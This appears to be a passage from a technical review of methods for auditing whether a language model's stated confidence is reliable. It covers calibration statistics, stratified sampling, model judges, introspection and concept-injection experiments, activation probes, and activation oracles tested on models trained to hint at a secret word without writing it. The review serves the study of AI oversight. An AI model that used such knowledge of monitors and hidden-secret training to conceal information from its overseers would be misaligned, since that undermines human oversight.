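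The test was also easier than a real long answer in some ways. The prompt asked for separate claims that could be checked one by one, whereas ordinary paragraphs contain claims that depend on each other. The test also had to leave out the 12 unsettled claims, and a reader may need a marker most for claims an encyclopedia doesn't cover.

A larger test should compare claims within the same answer. Otherwise, a marker could do well by rating every claim about famous people high and every claim about obscure people low. A marker would fail this test if it ranked the false claims in a biography no lower than the true ones, even if its AUROC over all biographies was high.

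### What a pass would tell a user

Suppose a marker passes all five tests and gives a new claim a mark of 0.9. If the claim resembles the tested ones in subject, difficulty and form, and the model produced it under similar conditions, the user can conclude that about nine in ten such claims are true, but not that this particular one is. The mark is still enough to decide which claims to check first, or to skip the check where one error in ten is acceptable.

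Higher marks need more evidence. If a developer checks 100 claims marked 0.99 and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be 3%, since at that rate a sample of 100 would contain no errors about one time in twenty ($0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$). The results apply only to the model version tested, so the developer needs to repeat the tests after updating the model.

A marker that passes the tests is also more reasonable to trust on claims that nobody can check, especially if it kept working across very different subjects. But passing can't confirm that the marker works on those claims, and it doesn't show that the number comes from the model's internal state.

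## Auditing with questions and answers only

An outsider can run all five of those tests on a model's stated confidence without access to the model's activations or weights. In an output-only audit, the auditor asks questions, reads the answers and checks the claims. This can establish how often claims at each confidence level are true, but only for claims that somebody can check.

### How many claims to check

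The auditor collects claims that the model has marked in ordinary use, draws a random sample from each confidence level, and gives the samples to a checker who can't see the marks. How close the share of true claims at each level should be to the stated number depends on the size of the sample. If a share $\hat p$ of $n$ sampled claims is true, a standard 95% interval for the true share, called the Wilson interval, is

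$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

Suppose the auditor checks 20 claims marked 90% and finds that 16 are true. The confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%, which includes 90%, so the auditor can't conclude that the marker is wrong. If the auditor instead checks 100 claims and finds that 82 are true, the share is almost the same, but the larger sample narrows the interval to about 73% to 88%. This excludes 90%, so the auditor can conclude that the marker is overconfident at this level.

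An auditor has to check many more claims to detect a small error in the marker than a large one. If claims marked 90% are true 80% of the time, the auditor needs to check about 85 of them for a four-in-five chance of detecting the problem. If they are true 85% of the time, the auditor needs to check about 315.

Testing many levels also produces false alarms. With ten levels and a 95% interval for each, a perfectly calibrated marker has about a 40% chance of failing at least once. An auditor can use wider intervals, or retest any failing level with a fresh sample before reporting a fault.

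### Confidence-stratified auditing

An auditor may also want to know how accurate the model is overall. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, show how to estimate this from a partial check, using the model's confidence only to sort its answers into groups. If group $j$ contains a share $\pi_j$ of all the answers, and a share $\hat\theta_j$ of the checked answers in that group is right, the estimate is

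$$\hat\theta = \sum_j \pi_j \hat\theta_j$$

Suppose a model gives 900 answers with high confidence and 100 with low confidence. The auditor checks 50 from each group and finds that 45 of the high-confidence answers and 20 of the low-confidence ones are right. The plain average is 65%, which is misleading because half the sample came from a group with a tenth of the answers. Weighting each group by its share of the answers gives $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.4$, or 85%.

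The auditor doesn't need to trust the model's confidence to use this method. If the model had assigned its marks at random, both groups would be about equally accurate, and the weighted estimate would still be right on average. The same would be true if the model had marked its less accurate answers as the more reliable ones. Informative marks only make the estimate more precise, because answers within a group are then more alike.

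The estimate is valid because the answers are drawn at random. If an auditor checks 200 of 8,000 answers and finds 80% right, the other 7,800 could still all be wrong or all be right, so those checks alone allow any overall accuracy from 2% to 99.5%. Random sampling makes such extremes very unlikely. If the developer chose the 200 answers, the auditor would lose this protection.

Choi and colleagues tested ten models on up to 8,000 exam questions from MMLU-Pro and eight models on 1,000 questions with images from MMMU-Pro. Answers with higher confidence were generally more accurate, but the confidence was often far too high. On the image questions, average confidence exceeded accuracy for all eight models, by 10.1 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5 and by up to 59.6 points for the others.

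They then simulated 5,000 audits of GPT-5.5, which had answered 80.54% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly. With 200 checked answers, the typical error of the estimate was 4.56 points if they drew equal numbers from each confidence group and 2.46 points if they drew in proportion to each group's size. Using the true accuracies to choose the best possible allocation, which a real auditor couldn't do, reduced the error only to 2.41 points.

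An ordinary random sample of 200 would have a typical error of about 2.8 points, so sorting by confidence gave a fairly small improvement. Checking equal numbers of claims from each confidence level was worse than not sorting at all, but it is still better for testing the marker itself, because each level needs enough checked claims. An auditor who wants both a good overall estimate and a test of the marker could sample the rare levels more heavily and use the weights to correct the estimate.

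For a guarantee that holds whatever the accuracy of each group, proportional sampling needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}$$

checked answers, where $\epsilon$ is the largest acceptable error and $\delta$ the acceptable chance of exceeding it. For an error of at most 5 points with 95% probability, this is about 740. The guarantee is cautious, since 200 answers came close to this precision in the simulations. Those simulations used multiple-choice questions with known answers, so they didn't test how the method copes with human checkers' mistakes or with claims in ordinary prose.

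### Using another model as the checker

Human checks are expensive, so an auditor may ask a second model to judge the answers. The auditor then needs to correct for the judge's mistakes. If the judge accepts a share $s$ of right answers and a share $\alpha$ of wrong ones, and accepts a share $q$ of all answers, the true accuracy is

$$\theta = \frac{q-\alpha}{s-\alpha}$$

For example, if a judge accepts 90% of right answers, 40% of wrong ones and 80% of all answers, then 80% of the answers are right. But people have to check answers to estimate $s$ and $\alpha$, and when the two are close, small errors in these estimates cause large errors in the calculated accuracy.

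Choi and colleagues compared 56 pairs of judge and judged model on MMLU-Pro. The judge reduced the number of human checks needed for the same precision in only six pairs, and it never did so on the image questions. Claude Sonnet 5 was right in 84% of its verdicts on GPT-5.5, but a judge that accepted every answer would have been right in about 81%. Measuring Sonnet's error rates well enough would have taken four times as many human checks as auditing GPT-5.5 directly. This comparison also leaves out the work of finding enough right and wrong answers to measure those rates, so it favours the judge.

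### Mason and Anand's two-worlds theorem

All these methods require claims that somebody can check. Mason and Anand (2026) go further in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, arguing that a supervisor who sees only a model's answers can't reliably tell honest ones from plausible fabrications, whatever the model's size or training. They support this with two theorems.

The first theorem concerns questions such as what a Dr. Yamamoto concluded in a 2021 study of mitochondrial decay. In one possible world, the study exists, and Mason and Anand define honesty as giving its conclusion. In another, there is no such researcher, and the honest response is to abstain. They assume that the model's policy, meaning the probability it gives to each response, depends only on the question. If $\epsilon$ is the failure rate they allow, honesty in both worlds requires

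$$\pi(\text{correct answer} \mid q) \ge 1-\epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \pi(\text{abstain} \mid q) \ge 1-\epsilon$$

The two probabilities add up to at least $2(1-\epsilon)$. When $\epsilon$ is below 0.5, this sum is more than 1, which is impossible, so no single policy can be honest in both worlds.

The proof is valid, but it requires the same policy to be honest in two worlds, and a real model is trained on text from only one of them. If Dr. Yamamoto had published the study, the training text might have described it, which would have given the model different weights. The model in each world would then have its own policy, which would only need to be honest in that world, so there would be no contradiction.

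The premise does hold when the training text would have been the same in both worlds, as with a private fact or an event after training. But the model cannot know the answer in those cases, so "I don't know" would be an honest response. Mason and Anand's definition would count it as dishonest whenever an answer exists. A reliability marker also allows responses that the theorem leaves out, such as a likely answer with 30% confidence.

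Reading a model's activations as well as its answers wouldn't help an auditor tell the two worlds apart, because a model with the same weights computes the same activations for the same question in both. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the problem lies in relying on text. Mason and Anand propose getting around the theorem by giving the model outside information, such as documents from a trustworthy source.

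### Their theorem about learning

In the second theorem, the model can read documents, which may differ between the two worlds. The theorem assumes a supervisor who rewards the model's answers but lacks the resources to check a particular plausible fabrication. In both worlds the supervisor sees the same question and the same answer, with no verdict on whether it is true. The reward is therefore the same, and the resulting change to the model's weights is the same on average. Mason and Anand conclude that no learning algorithm can teach the model to give this answer in the world where it may be right and abstain in the world where it is made up.

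They checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. For this theorem, as they acknowledge, Lean verified only that the changes to the weights are the same. They argue informally from this that honest behaviour is impossible to learn, but that conclusion doesn't follow.

Suppose the supervisor can check answers about well-known studies, and rewards the model for answering when its documents support an answer and for abstaining when they don't. The model may learn this as a general rule. It would then answer a question about Dr. Yamamoto in one world and abstain in the other because the documents differ, even though nobody checked that answer. To rule this out, the theorem would have to assume that nothing learned from checkable claims carries over to uncheckable ones.

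The evidence on that assumption is mixed. Xi and colleagues' training on TriviaQA greatly improved calibration on other factual questions, but the RLCR model remained badly calibrated on SimpleQA. So some learning probably carries over to uncheckable claims, though nobody can measure how much.

The theorem also applies the supervisor's budget to each claim separately. A supervisor who lacks the resources to check a difficult claim every time may still be able to check it one time in a hundred. An auditor who investigates a small random sample of the difficult claims will get verdicts that the theorem assumes are unavailable. Mason and Anand add that the theorem is about supervision after deployment rather than training, which makes it unclear what kind of learning it is meant to rule out.

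They also argue that adding more judges doesn't help, because each one sees only what the previous one passed on. This is true of judges in such a chain, but an output-only auditor can go back to the original answer, which they exempt from the argument, and ask the model further questions, which their proof excludes.

A narrower conclusion holds despite these objections. If nobody can check a claim, even with unlimited effort, the auditor has to rely on how the marker performed on similar claims.

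### Confidence about invented subjects

Mason and Anand also asked models from four families (OLMo-3, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral) how confident they were in their answers. They report AUROCs of 0.28 to 0.36 for this stated confidence. Since 0.5 is chance, this would mean that the models were usually more confident when they were wrong.

They describe five types of question:

- common facts, such as the capital of France
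- true but implausible facts, such as the cube-shaped droppings of wombats
- plausible inventions, such as a syndrome with a made-up name
- obvious inventions, such as a treaty that never existed
- questions about private or future matters that the model couldn't know

Confidence was moderate on the facts and highest on the plausible inventions. The main experiment used 200 questions. 100 of them had answers, and the other 100 were about fictional people, papers and events, invented citations, and private or future matters.

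Other studies find the opposite. In Choi and colleagues' tests, more confident answers were generally more accurate, and Meyer and colleagues found AUROCs above 0.9 on TriviaQA. The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. TriviaQA and MMLU-Pro questions have real answers, so errors come mostly from gaps in knowledge or faulty reasoning. Many of Mason and Anand's questions presuppose something false. A model that accepts the presupposition and writes fluently about an invented syndrome may be confidently wrong in a way that ordinary questions rarely reveal.

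Scoring could also have contributed to these figures. Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.8 to its correct answers about real subjects and 0.95 to its correct statements that invented treaties never existed. If an analyst counted the real subjects as positive cases and the invented ones as negative, the AUROC would be 0, although every answer was right. Mason and Anand say they compared confidence with accuracy, but they give no table or detailed method, so it is hard to tell whether a similar scoring problem affected their figures.

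They recommend that developers release another signal alongside the text, the entropy of each token. If $p_v$ is the probability the model gives to each possible next token $v$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

Entropy is low when one token is much more likely than the rest and high when the model spreads its probability over many. Its AUROC of 0.757 measures how well it separated questions with answers from questions without them, not right answers from wrong ones. "I don't know" can be the right response to a question without an answer, and Mason and Anand note that such refusals have low entropy, as confident correct answers do. The paper also describes fabrications inconsistently, as having high entropy in one figure caption and lower entropy in another.

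A more practical experiment used entropy to choose which answers to check. The table gives the share of acceptable answers after checking 10%, 20% or 30% of all answers. The row for random choice, which is not from the paper, gives the share expected if every check corrected any error it found.

| How to choose answers to check | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random (calculated) | 78.2% | 80.6% | 83.1% |
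| By length | 79.2% | 82.8% | 87.6% |
| By entropy | 81.7% | 86.7% | 90.2% |
| By entropy, with a lookup for citations | 81.1% | 87.7% | 91.8% |

Without any checks, 75.8% of answers were acceptable. Choosing which answers to check by entropy worked better than choosing by length, but length, which anyone can see from the text, also did better than random choice. So the text carried some information about which answers were fabricated. The experiment didn't test choosing by stated confidence.

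Questions about invented subjects are still useful in an audit. They are easy to grade because the auditor knows that any specific answer is wrong. Their results should be reported separately from those for ordinary questions, because when the two are combined, the same marker can look good or bad depending on the proportion of each.

### The Delegate Game

A model may state its confidence accurately but not act on it, or it may act on a sense of confidence that it reports inaccurately. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) avoids self-reports by testing what models do when they are likely to be wrong. His Delegate Game draws on experiments in which animals can skip difficult trials.

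The model first takes a test that records which questions it can answer, then plays a game with the same questions, without being asked for its confidence in either. In the game, it can either answer each question or pass it to a teammate. The prompt shows how well the teammate did in an earlier round, and the goal is for the two together to get as many questions right as possible.

Suppose the model and the teammate would each get 60% of the questions right. If the model always answers, always delegates or chooses at random, the team gets 60%. If it delegates exactly the questions it would get wrong, and the teammate gets 60% of those right, the team gets 84%.

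A model could do well in this game just by delegating questions that look hard. Ackerman therefore measured the correlation between delegation and earlier errors while controlling for topic, question length and similar cues. For some models, he also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. He tested 17 models released between early 2024 and August 2025 on scientific and factual questions, both multiple-choice and short-answer.

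Many models delegated more on questions they had got wrong, but the correlation never exceeded 0.3, where 1 would be perfect. Entropy over the answer options predicted delegation better, with a correlation of nearly 0.5 for the best model. Measuring it requires token probabilities, which only some companies provide to outsiders. Newer models generally did better.

Cues about difficulty often predicted delegation as well as these signals did, and they could mislead the models. Several models delegated questions with numerical answers more often, although they had done better than average on such questions. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 raised the team's score above what it would have been if the model had always answered or always delegated. It did so on two of the four question sets, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points.

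A model can have a useful signal and still score low in the game. Some models, particularly OpenAI's, were reluctant to delegate even to a much better teammate. *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, an interim report on the same project, describes a version in which models had no teammate but could pass. The same models tended to pass too often or too rarely, so misjudging the teammate probably wasn't the main cause. A good score isn't conclusive either, because a model might have learned which kinds of question it tends to get wrong. Ackerman acknowledges his controls may not have removed every such cue.

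### Confidence and the decision to submit an answer

If a model withholds the answers it marks as doubtful, its confidence may seem more trustworthy. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested whether this follows. A model answered a question and stated its confidence, without knowing that another step was coming. It then saw its answer again and chose whether to submit it to a user or say "I don't know". For each combination of model, question set and prompt, Kumaran calculated

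$$\Delta = \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{decision}} - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

which is positive when stated confidence predicts the decision better than it predicts whether the answer is right. Over 46 combinations, with eight models and four question sets, the average was 0.16. Confidence still ranked right answers above wrong ones, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.77, so it didn't run backwards as in Mason and Anand's data.

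A positive gap doesn't by itself show that confidence measures something other than correctness. Suppose a model's confidence is an imperfect estimate of its chance of being right, and the model submits only the answers with a confidence of at least 0.7. Confidence then perfectly predicts which answers the model submits, with an AUROC of 1, but predicts correctness less well.

To deal with this, Kumaran used the probability that the model assigned to its chosen option, which was a better guide to correctness in models that answer without reasoning first. He removed the part of stated confidence that this probability could explain and tested the remainder. Across four such models and two question sets, the remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (median 0.49). An earlier study, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026),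 also found that stated confidence helped predict abstention after controlling for the answer's probability.

The gap was just as large in four reasoning models, but the explanation is less certain for them. The probability of the final option measured their uncertainty poorly, and stated confidence predicted correctness better than that probability did in four of the seven combinations where Kumaran could compare them. Removing that probability may therefore have left some information about correctness in stated confidence.

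Kumaran concludes that a model's stated confidence is better understood as a sign of readiness to commit to an answer than as an estimate of its correctness. But a model that misjudged its correctness would behave the same way. For example, a model that overrates its answers about familiar subjects will submit them with high confidence even though they are often wrong. Questions and answers alone can't distinguish these two explanations, and Kumaran accepts that an inaccurate estimate can still count as confidence.

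He also examined the activations of Gemma 4 31B just after it answered, before the prompt mentioned the choice to submit or abstain. A probe predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.66 for a probe trained to predict correctness. Changing the activations along a direction associated with stated confidence, but not with the answer's probability, also changed how often the model abstained. Stated confidence and the decision therefore seem to share an internal source, but that source could still be a mistaken estimate of correctness.

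An auditor shouldn't treat agreement between a model's confidence and its decisions as evidence that either is accurate. A more useful measure is how much more often the model withholds wrong answers than right ones. With Kumaran's standard prompt, every model withheld wrong answers more often on every question set, but by only 3 to 26 percentage points.

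## Auditing with access to activations

Kumaran had to alter Gemma's activations to find that the model's stated confidence and its decision to submit an answer seem to share an internal source. An auditor who can alter activations can also test whether a model's report of reliability comes from the internal state it describes.

Calibration can't show whether a model's stated confidence depends on whether it has stored the particular fact. Suppose a model gets 40% of questions about obscure people right and 90% of questions about famous people, and has learned to state 40% when a name is unfamiliar and 90% when it isn't. Its numbers are perfectly calibrated and rank its answers better than chance, but they depend only on how familiar the name is. If we erased one famous person's birthplace from its weights and changed nothing else, it would still state 90%. Another model, whose confidence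 depends on whether it has recalled a birthplace, could be just as well calibrated, but its number would drop after the deletion.

Lindsey's Anthropic study *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) sets four criteria for a model's description of its own state. The description must be accurate. It must be grounded, so that it would change if the state changed. The state must influence the description inside the model, not through text the model has already written. The model must also register that it is in the state before describing it. In Lindsey's example, neurons that push a model to write the word "love" are stimulated. If someone then asks the model what it is thinking about, it may write "I am thinking about love" without having recognised that it was in that state. Of the four criteria, a good calibration score is evidence only of accuracy.

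Researchers also ask whether a model has privileged access, the ability to report facts about itself that an outside observer couldn't work out from the same inputs and outputs. The model with the 40% rule doesn't have it, because anyone who knew the rule could predict its reports.

### Comparing the report with a probe

The simplest design compares a probe's scores with the model's stated numbers. Xi and colleagues did this with Qwen, and the probe did much better, so Qwen's activations contained information that was missing from its reports. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) found that the direction in the activations associated with stated confidence was almost unrelated to the one associated with correctness.

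A close match between probe and report is harder to interpret, because a probe can match a report while reading information that doesn't affect it. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, could read confidence and correctness from Gemma 3 27B's activations at many tokens, including some where altering the activations had no effect on the stated confidence. In the 40% rule example, a probe that detected unfamiliar names would match the stated numbers exactly.

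An auditor can learn more from cases where fame is a poor guide to what the model can recall, such as an obscure person whose birthplace it can recall or a famous one whose birthplace it can't. If the stated number is still high for the famous person and low for the obscure one, the model is probably basing it on fame.

### Altering the state behind the report

A stronger test is to change the internal state and see whether the model's report changes too. Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this with Gemma on TriviaQA questions. They gave the model a question and its own earlier answer, then asked for a confidence category. They concentrated on two tokens, the line break just after the answer and the colon just before the confidence category. A language model can't use text that comes later, so Gemma's activations at the line break couldn't depend on the request for confidence.

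They altered the activations in several ways:

- They added a direction associated with high or low confidence at the line break. Gemma's stated confidence rose or fell accordingly. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25, while the same change at the colon worked best in layers 30 to 35.
- They replaced the activations for the answer with averages from other questions, which lowered Gemma's confidence to the bottom category. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone brought part of the confidence back.
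- They took the activations at the line break from a question where Gemma had low confidence and put them into one where it had high confidence. Its stated confidence fell, although the question and answer were the same as before. Swaps between two high-confidence questions had no such effect.
- They stopped the colon from drawing on the question and answer. This changed about 10% of the reports, no more than a control did. With a short prompt, stopping it from drawing on the line break changed about 21%.

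These results suggest that Gemma assesses its answer just after giving it and retrieves that assessment when asked for its confidence. The assessment reflects more than how probable the answer's tokens were. Six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. The team found a similar role for the line break in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model, though Magistral's confidence signal was spread over more of the text.

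This is good evidence that stated confidence depends on an internal state, but that state could be something like "unfamiliar name, so 40%". A model following that rule might store the result at the line break, and swapping that result into another question would also change the confidence reported there. Gemma's confidence also predicted correctness only moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.71, lower than the 0.75 for the average log probability of the answer's tokens. Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether the process counts as introspection in a stronger sense.

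Miao and Ungar's method deals with part of this problem. For each question, they compare responses in which the same model stated high and low confidence. If $\bar h_q^{\,\text{high}}$ and $\bar h_q^{\,\text{low}}$ are the average activations for the two groups, the direction for stated confidence is

$$v = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\bigl(\bar h_q^{\,\text{high}} - \bar h_q^{\,\text{low}}\bigr)$$

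where $Q$ is the set of questions with both kinds of response. They then rescale $v$ to the typical size of the activations at that layer and add a multiple of it to see how the stated number changes. Each difference comes from a single question, so the topic and the difficulty cancel out, and so would a person's obscurity.

The direction for stated confidence is almost unrelated to correctness, so an auditor should also alter the activations along the direction that predicts correctness, a test missing from Xi and colleagues' study. If the stated number changes, the report draws on the information that predicts correctness. If the number changes only when the activations are altered along the direction for stated confidence, the report is grounded in an internal state that is a poor guide to reliability.

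### Comparing the model with an outside observer

The third design gives another model the same inputs and trains it to predict the report. If this second model does as well as the model under audit, the report doesn't require private information. As Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) explain in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Song and colleagues (2025) set a higher standard by requiring the model's self-reports to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

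*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) reported an early positive result. Models fine-tuned to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations did better than other models with the same information about them. But they struggled to predict long outputs such as stories, and the training didn't carry over to related tasks such as coordinating with copies of the same model.

One objection is that a model can predict its behaviour by simulating it. If asked whether its answer would begin with a vowel, it can work out the answer and check the first letter. Singh and colleagues accept that this is privileged access, since an outsider couldn't get the model's answer from the prompt, but it doesn't require the model to represent its own internal state. Simulation helps less with predicting reliability, because a model that has worked out its answer still has to judge whether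 it is right.

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict their own and each other's correctness on MMLU questions. When the models couldn't see the answers, they were about equally good at predicting Qwen's correctness, and the same was true for Llama's. If either model had private information about what it knew, it should have predicted its own correctness better than the other model did.

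Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) reply in *Masked by Consensus* that such comparisons can hide private information because models mostly succeed and fail on the same questions. Their three main models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, agreed in this way on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. A signal that predicts whether Llama will succeed is therefore also a good predictor of whether Qwen will.

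One study trained probes to predict each model's correctness from its own activations or from another model's. On the full test sets, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. The study then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these, a model's own activations gave better predictions for all three models when the questions were factual, but gave no advantage on mathematics. The factual advantage grew in the deeper layers, which would make sense if it reflected whether the model had recalled the fact.

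However, the advantage is very small. The team's figure of about 5% is a share of the distance between the other model's AUROC and a perfect score. On TriviaQA, in a version of the comparison that added a larger model, the advantage was 0.015 to 0.034 of AUROC for the three smaller models. These figures imply that the probes on a model's own activations scored only about 0.50 to 0.57. The choice of questions also exaggerates the difference, because anything Llama's activations reveal about Llama's own success is misleading for predicting Qwen's when Qwen does the opposite. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that models have private information about facts, but too little information to be useful as a marker on those questions.

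An outside observer can sometimes be much simpler than a language model. In an experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), models answered questions while the prompt contradicted a fact they had stored, for example by giving Rome as the capital of France. The team measured how strongly the activations favoured each answer, sorted the results into three levels, and found that models could learn to predict the level from examples. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the input representations of two names, such as "France" and "Rome". It predicted the strength of the stored answer with 50% accuracy for Llama 3-70B and 57% for Gemma 3-27B, while the models themselves reached 46% and 48%. The comparison favours the classifier, which could train on several hundred examples while the models saw only 30. Still, it shows that a model could do this well without reading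 its own state. Singh and colleagues suggest that the classifier and the models may both rely on simple properties such as how common the names are.

### Other evidence for privileged access

Plunkett and colleagues (2025) ruled out this kind of guessing by using random preferences. As Singh and colleagues describe it, the team fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary people, for example between flats or refrigerators. Each person had random weights for five features, and the training data contained the choices but never the weights. When the team later asked the models how much each feature mattered, their reports correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that drove their choices. Training on examples of accurate self-reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 for new people.

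The original versions of the two models couldn't guess the weights, so common sense doesn't explain the result. But fine-tuning may have taught the models facts about their preferences, which they then recalled without inspecting how they made any choice. Similarly, a model might learn that it is bad at chemistry and lower its confidence on every chemistry question, which would be another rule like the 40% one.

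Two more studies support privileged access. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its answers helped to predict its behaviour more than explanations from models of other families that had given the same answers. In reasoning models, this advantage might come from having their own reasoning text, but it also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which don't write any. Naphade and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, report that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies, meaning how they tend to respond, though performance didn't simply carry over between tasks. Both results are about behaviour in general, so an auditor can't infer from them whether a model can detect that a particular belief is unreliable.

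### Injected concepts

Lindsey tested self-reports by planting the state that the model was supposed to report, a technique called concept injection. To obtain a pattern for "all caps", for example, he recorded a model's activations on text in capital letters and subtracted its activations on a control text. He then told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into its activations, added the pattern, and asked whether it noticed anything.

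Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time when it was injected at the right layer and strength. Anthropic's released models made no false detections in 100 control trials. In the all-caps example, Opus 4.1 began its response by noting an injected thought related to loudness or shouting, before the injection could have affected any text from which it might have inferred the concept. Lindsey warns that further details in these responses, such as how the thought feels, may be made up.

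In another experiment, he put an unrelated word, "bread", into a model's response and asked the model about it. The model answered that the word was an accident. When he also injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's earlier activations, it answered that the word was intended. This suggests that the model used its earlier activations to determine whether the word was its own.

Singh and colleagues object that the main experiment compared only normal and altered activations, so a model could pass by detecting something unusual without detecting that its activations had been altered. They added a condition that left the activations alone and put sentences such as "You are obsessed with X" at the start of the prompt. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern when they had to choose between an injected thought and no injection, but also classed many of the manipulated prompts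 as injections.

That mistake is understandable because the models had no option for a manipulated prompt. When the team added one, the models still couldn't tell a manipulated prompt from an injection. Llama performed near chance and mostly chose injection, while Qwen mostly chose "no intervention". Gemma 3 27B also failed. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue that models notice an anomaly but can't reliably identify the concept, and often guess a common word.

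One experiment in Lindsey's study partly answers this criticism. Claude models copied out a sentence while also naming a concept injected at the same tokens. All the models did this well above chance, so they could distinguish the text from the injected concept. Singh and colleagues couldn't test the same version of Claude because it isn't available outside Anthropic. They claim only that the original test can't establish introspection, not that their models lack it. Lindsey acknowledges that he didn't directly demonstrate the fourth criterion, that the model registers the state as its own. The two sides disagree more about how much "introspection" should imply than about the results.

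To call something self-monitoring, Singh and colleagues want evidence of a representation that is about another internal state. They point out that a rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded a certain size, and would often be right without any such self-monitoring. Such a rule might be enough for a reliability marker if it responded to the right thing. The more practical worry is that stated confidence may fall whenever anything is unusual, including odd formatting or an unfamiliar style. An auditor can test for this by making the prompt strange without changing what the model knows, and checking how far its stated confidence falls.

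### Masked introspection

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, August 2026) reported much more negative results for eight open models of 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. Ferrara ran the models on items from 12 ordinary benchmarks, altered their activations during some runs, and asked whether their computation had changed. He asked the same question in matched control runs without altering anything. The controls were needed because some models usually gave the same answer whether or not their activations had been altered. Qwen2.5-7B almost always answered that nothing had changed, while Mistral-7B reported a change in 95% of altered runs and 90% of unaltered ones.

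Over 11,216 pairs of runs, the yes-or-no reports had an AUROC of 0.5007. For comparison, the best Claude models detected 20% of injections with no false alarms, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.60. Probes on the activations told altered runs from unaltered ones with 95.8% accuracy for Qwen and 75.0% for Mistral, and in deeper layers they made no errors on 48 test examples. Ferrara also fine-tuned a version of Qwen to report such changes. This version was right in all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered test runs, which shows that the method could detect accurate reports if a model gave them.

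The confidence attached to the yes-or-no reports was more informative in two models. Qwen gave the same answer in every run that Ferrara could score for this comparison, but its average confidence was 0.62 when he had altered its activations and 0.86 when he hadn't. Confidence separated the two kinds of run with an AUROC of 0.647. For GLM-4-9B, confidence predicted whether the report was right with an AUROC of 0.587. These were the two highest of eight results, so they may be partly due to chance. Ferrara treats Qwen's result as established and GLM's as suggestive. Even Qwen's result could arise because its confidence falls whenever something disturbs its computation.

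The negative result is also narrower than one might expect from a study of eight models. All 11,216 pairs came from Qwen and Mistral. The test of all eight models had only 508 pairs, with 10 and 12 from the two models whose reports were hardest to score. Unlike Lindsey's concepts, Ferrara's alterations, such as setting activations to zero, had no meaning that a model could name. The models were also smaller than the Llama and Qwen models in which Singh and colleagues reproduced the detection of injected thoughts, and Ferrara accepts that larger models might do better.

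Singh and colleagues would discount the fine-tuned model's success because training may add a mechanism for one task without revealing a general ability. This matters less to a developer, who may be happy to add such a mechanism. But Ferrara trained and tested the model on alterations at the same layer and three tokens, so its perfect score doesn't show that it would detect any other alteration, let alone a false belief.

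A model's stated confidence in an answer has better support than its reports of tampering, because Kumaran and colleagues swapped activations that Gemma had produced in normal operation.

### Putting activations into words

An auditor doesn't have to rely on the model's own account. An activation oracle is a second language model that developers train to answer questions about another model's activations. In the version by Karvonen and colleagues (2025), the oracle and the model under audit are copies of the same chat model, each with a different adapter, a small set of added weights. The oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question. If $r$ is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder and $h$ is an activation from the other model, the oracle continues with

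$$\tilde r = r + s\,\lVert r\rVert\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

where $s$ is normally 1. This adds the direction of $h$ at a size the oracle can handle. The oracle never sees the other model's text. It learns to interpret the activations from about a million examples.

A fluent description may still come from the oracle's general knowledge and not from the activations. Ashuach and colleagues cite Li and colleagues (2025), who found that methods for describing activations could succeed on existing tests without access to the activations. The activations may also lack the information the oracle is meant to describe, as may have been the case with the source tags that Krasheninnikov and colleagues' probes did not detect.

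Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, avoided this problem by testing oracles on models that had learned to hint at a secret word without ever writing it. There were 20 possible words, so an oracle that ignored the activations couldn't be right more than one time in 20. The team tested four oracles of 8 to 27 billion parameters, with 6,000 samples for each oracle and method. The table gives the range across the four oracles.

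| Source of the oracle's confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring each of the 20 words | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
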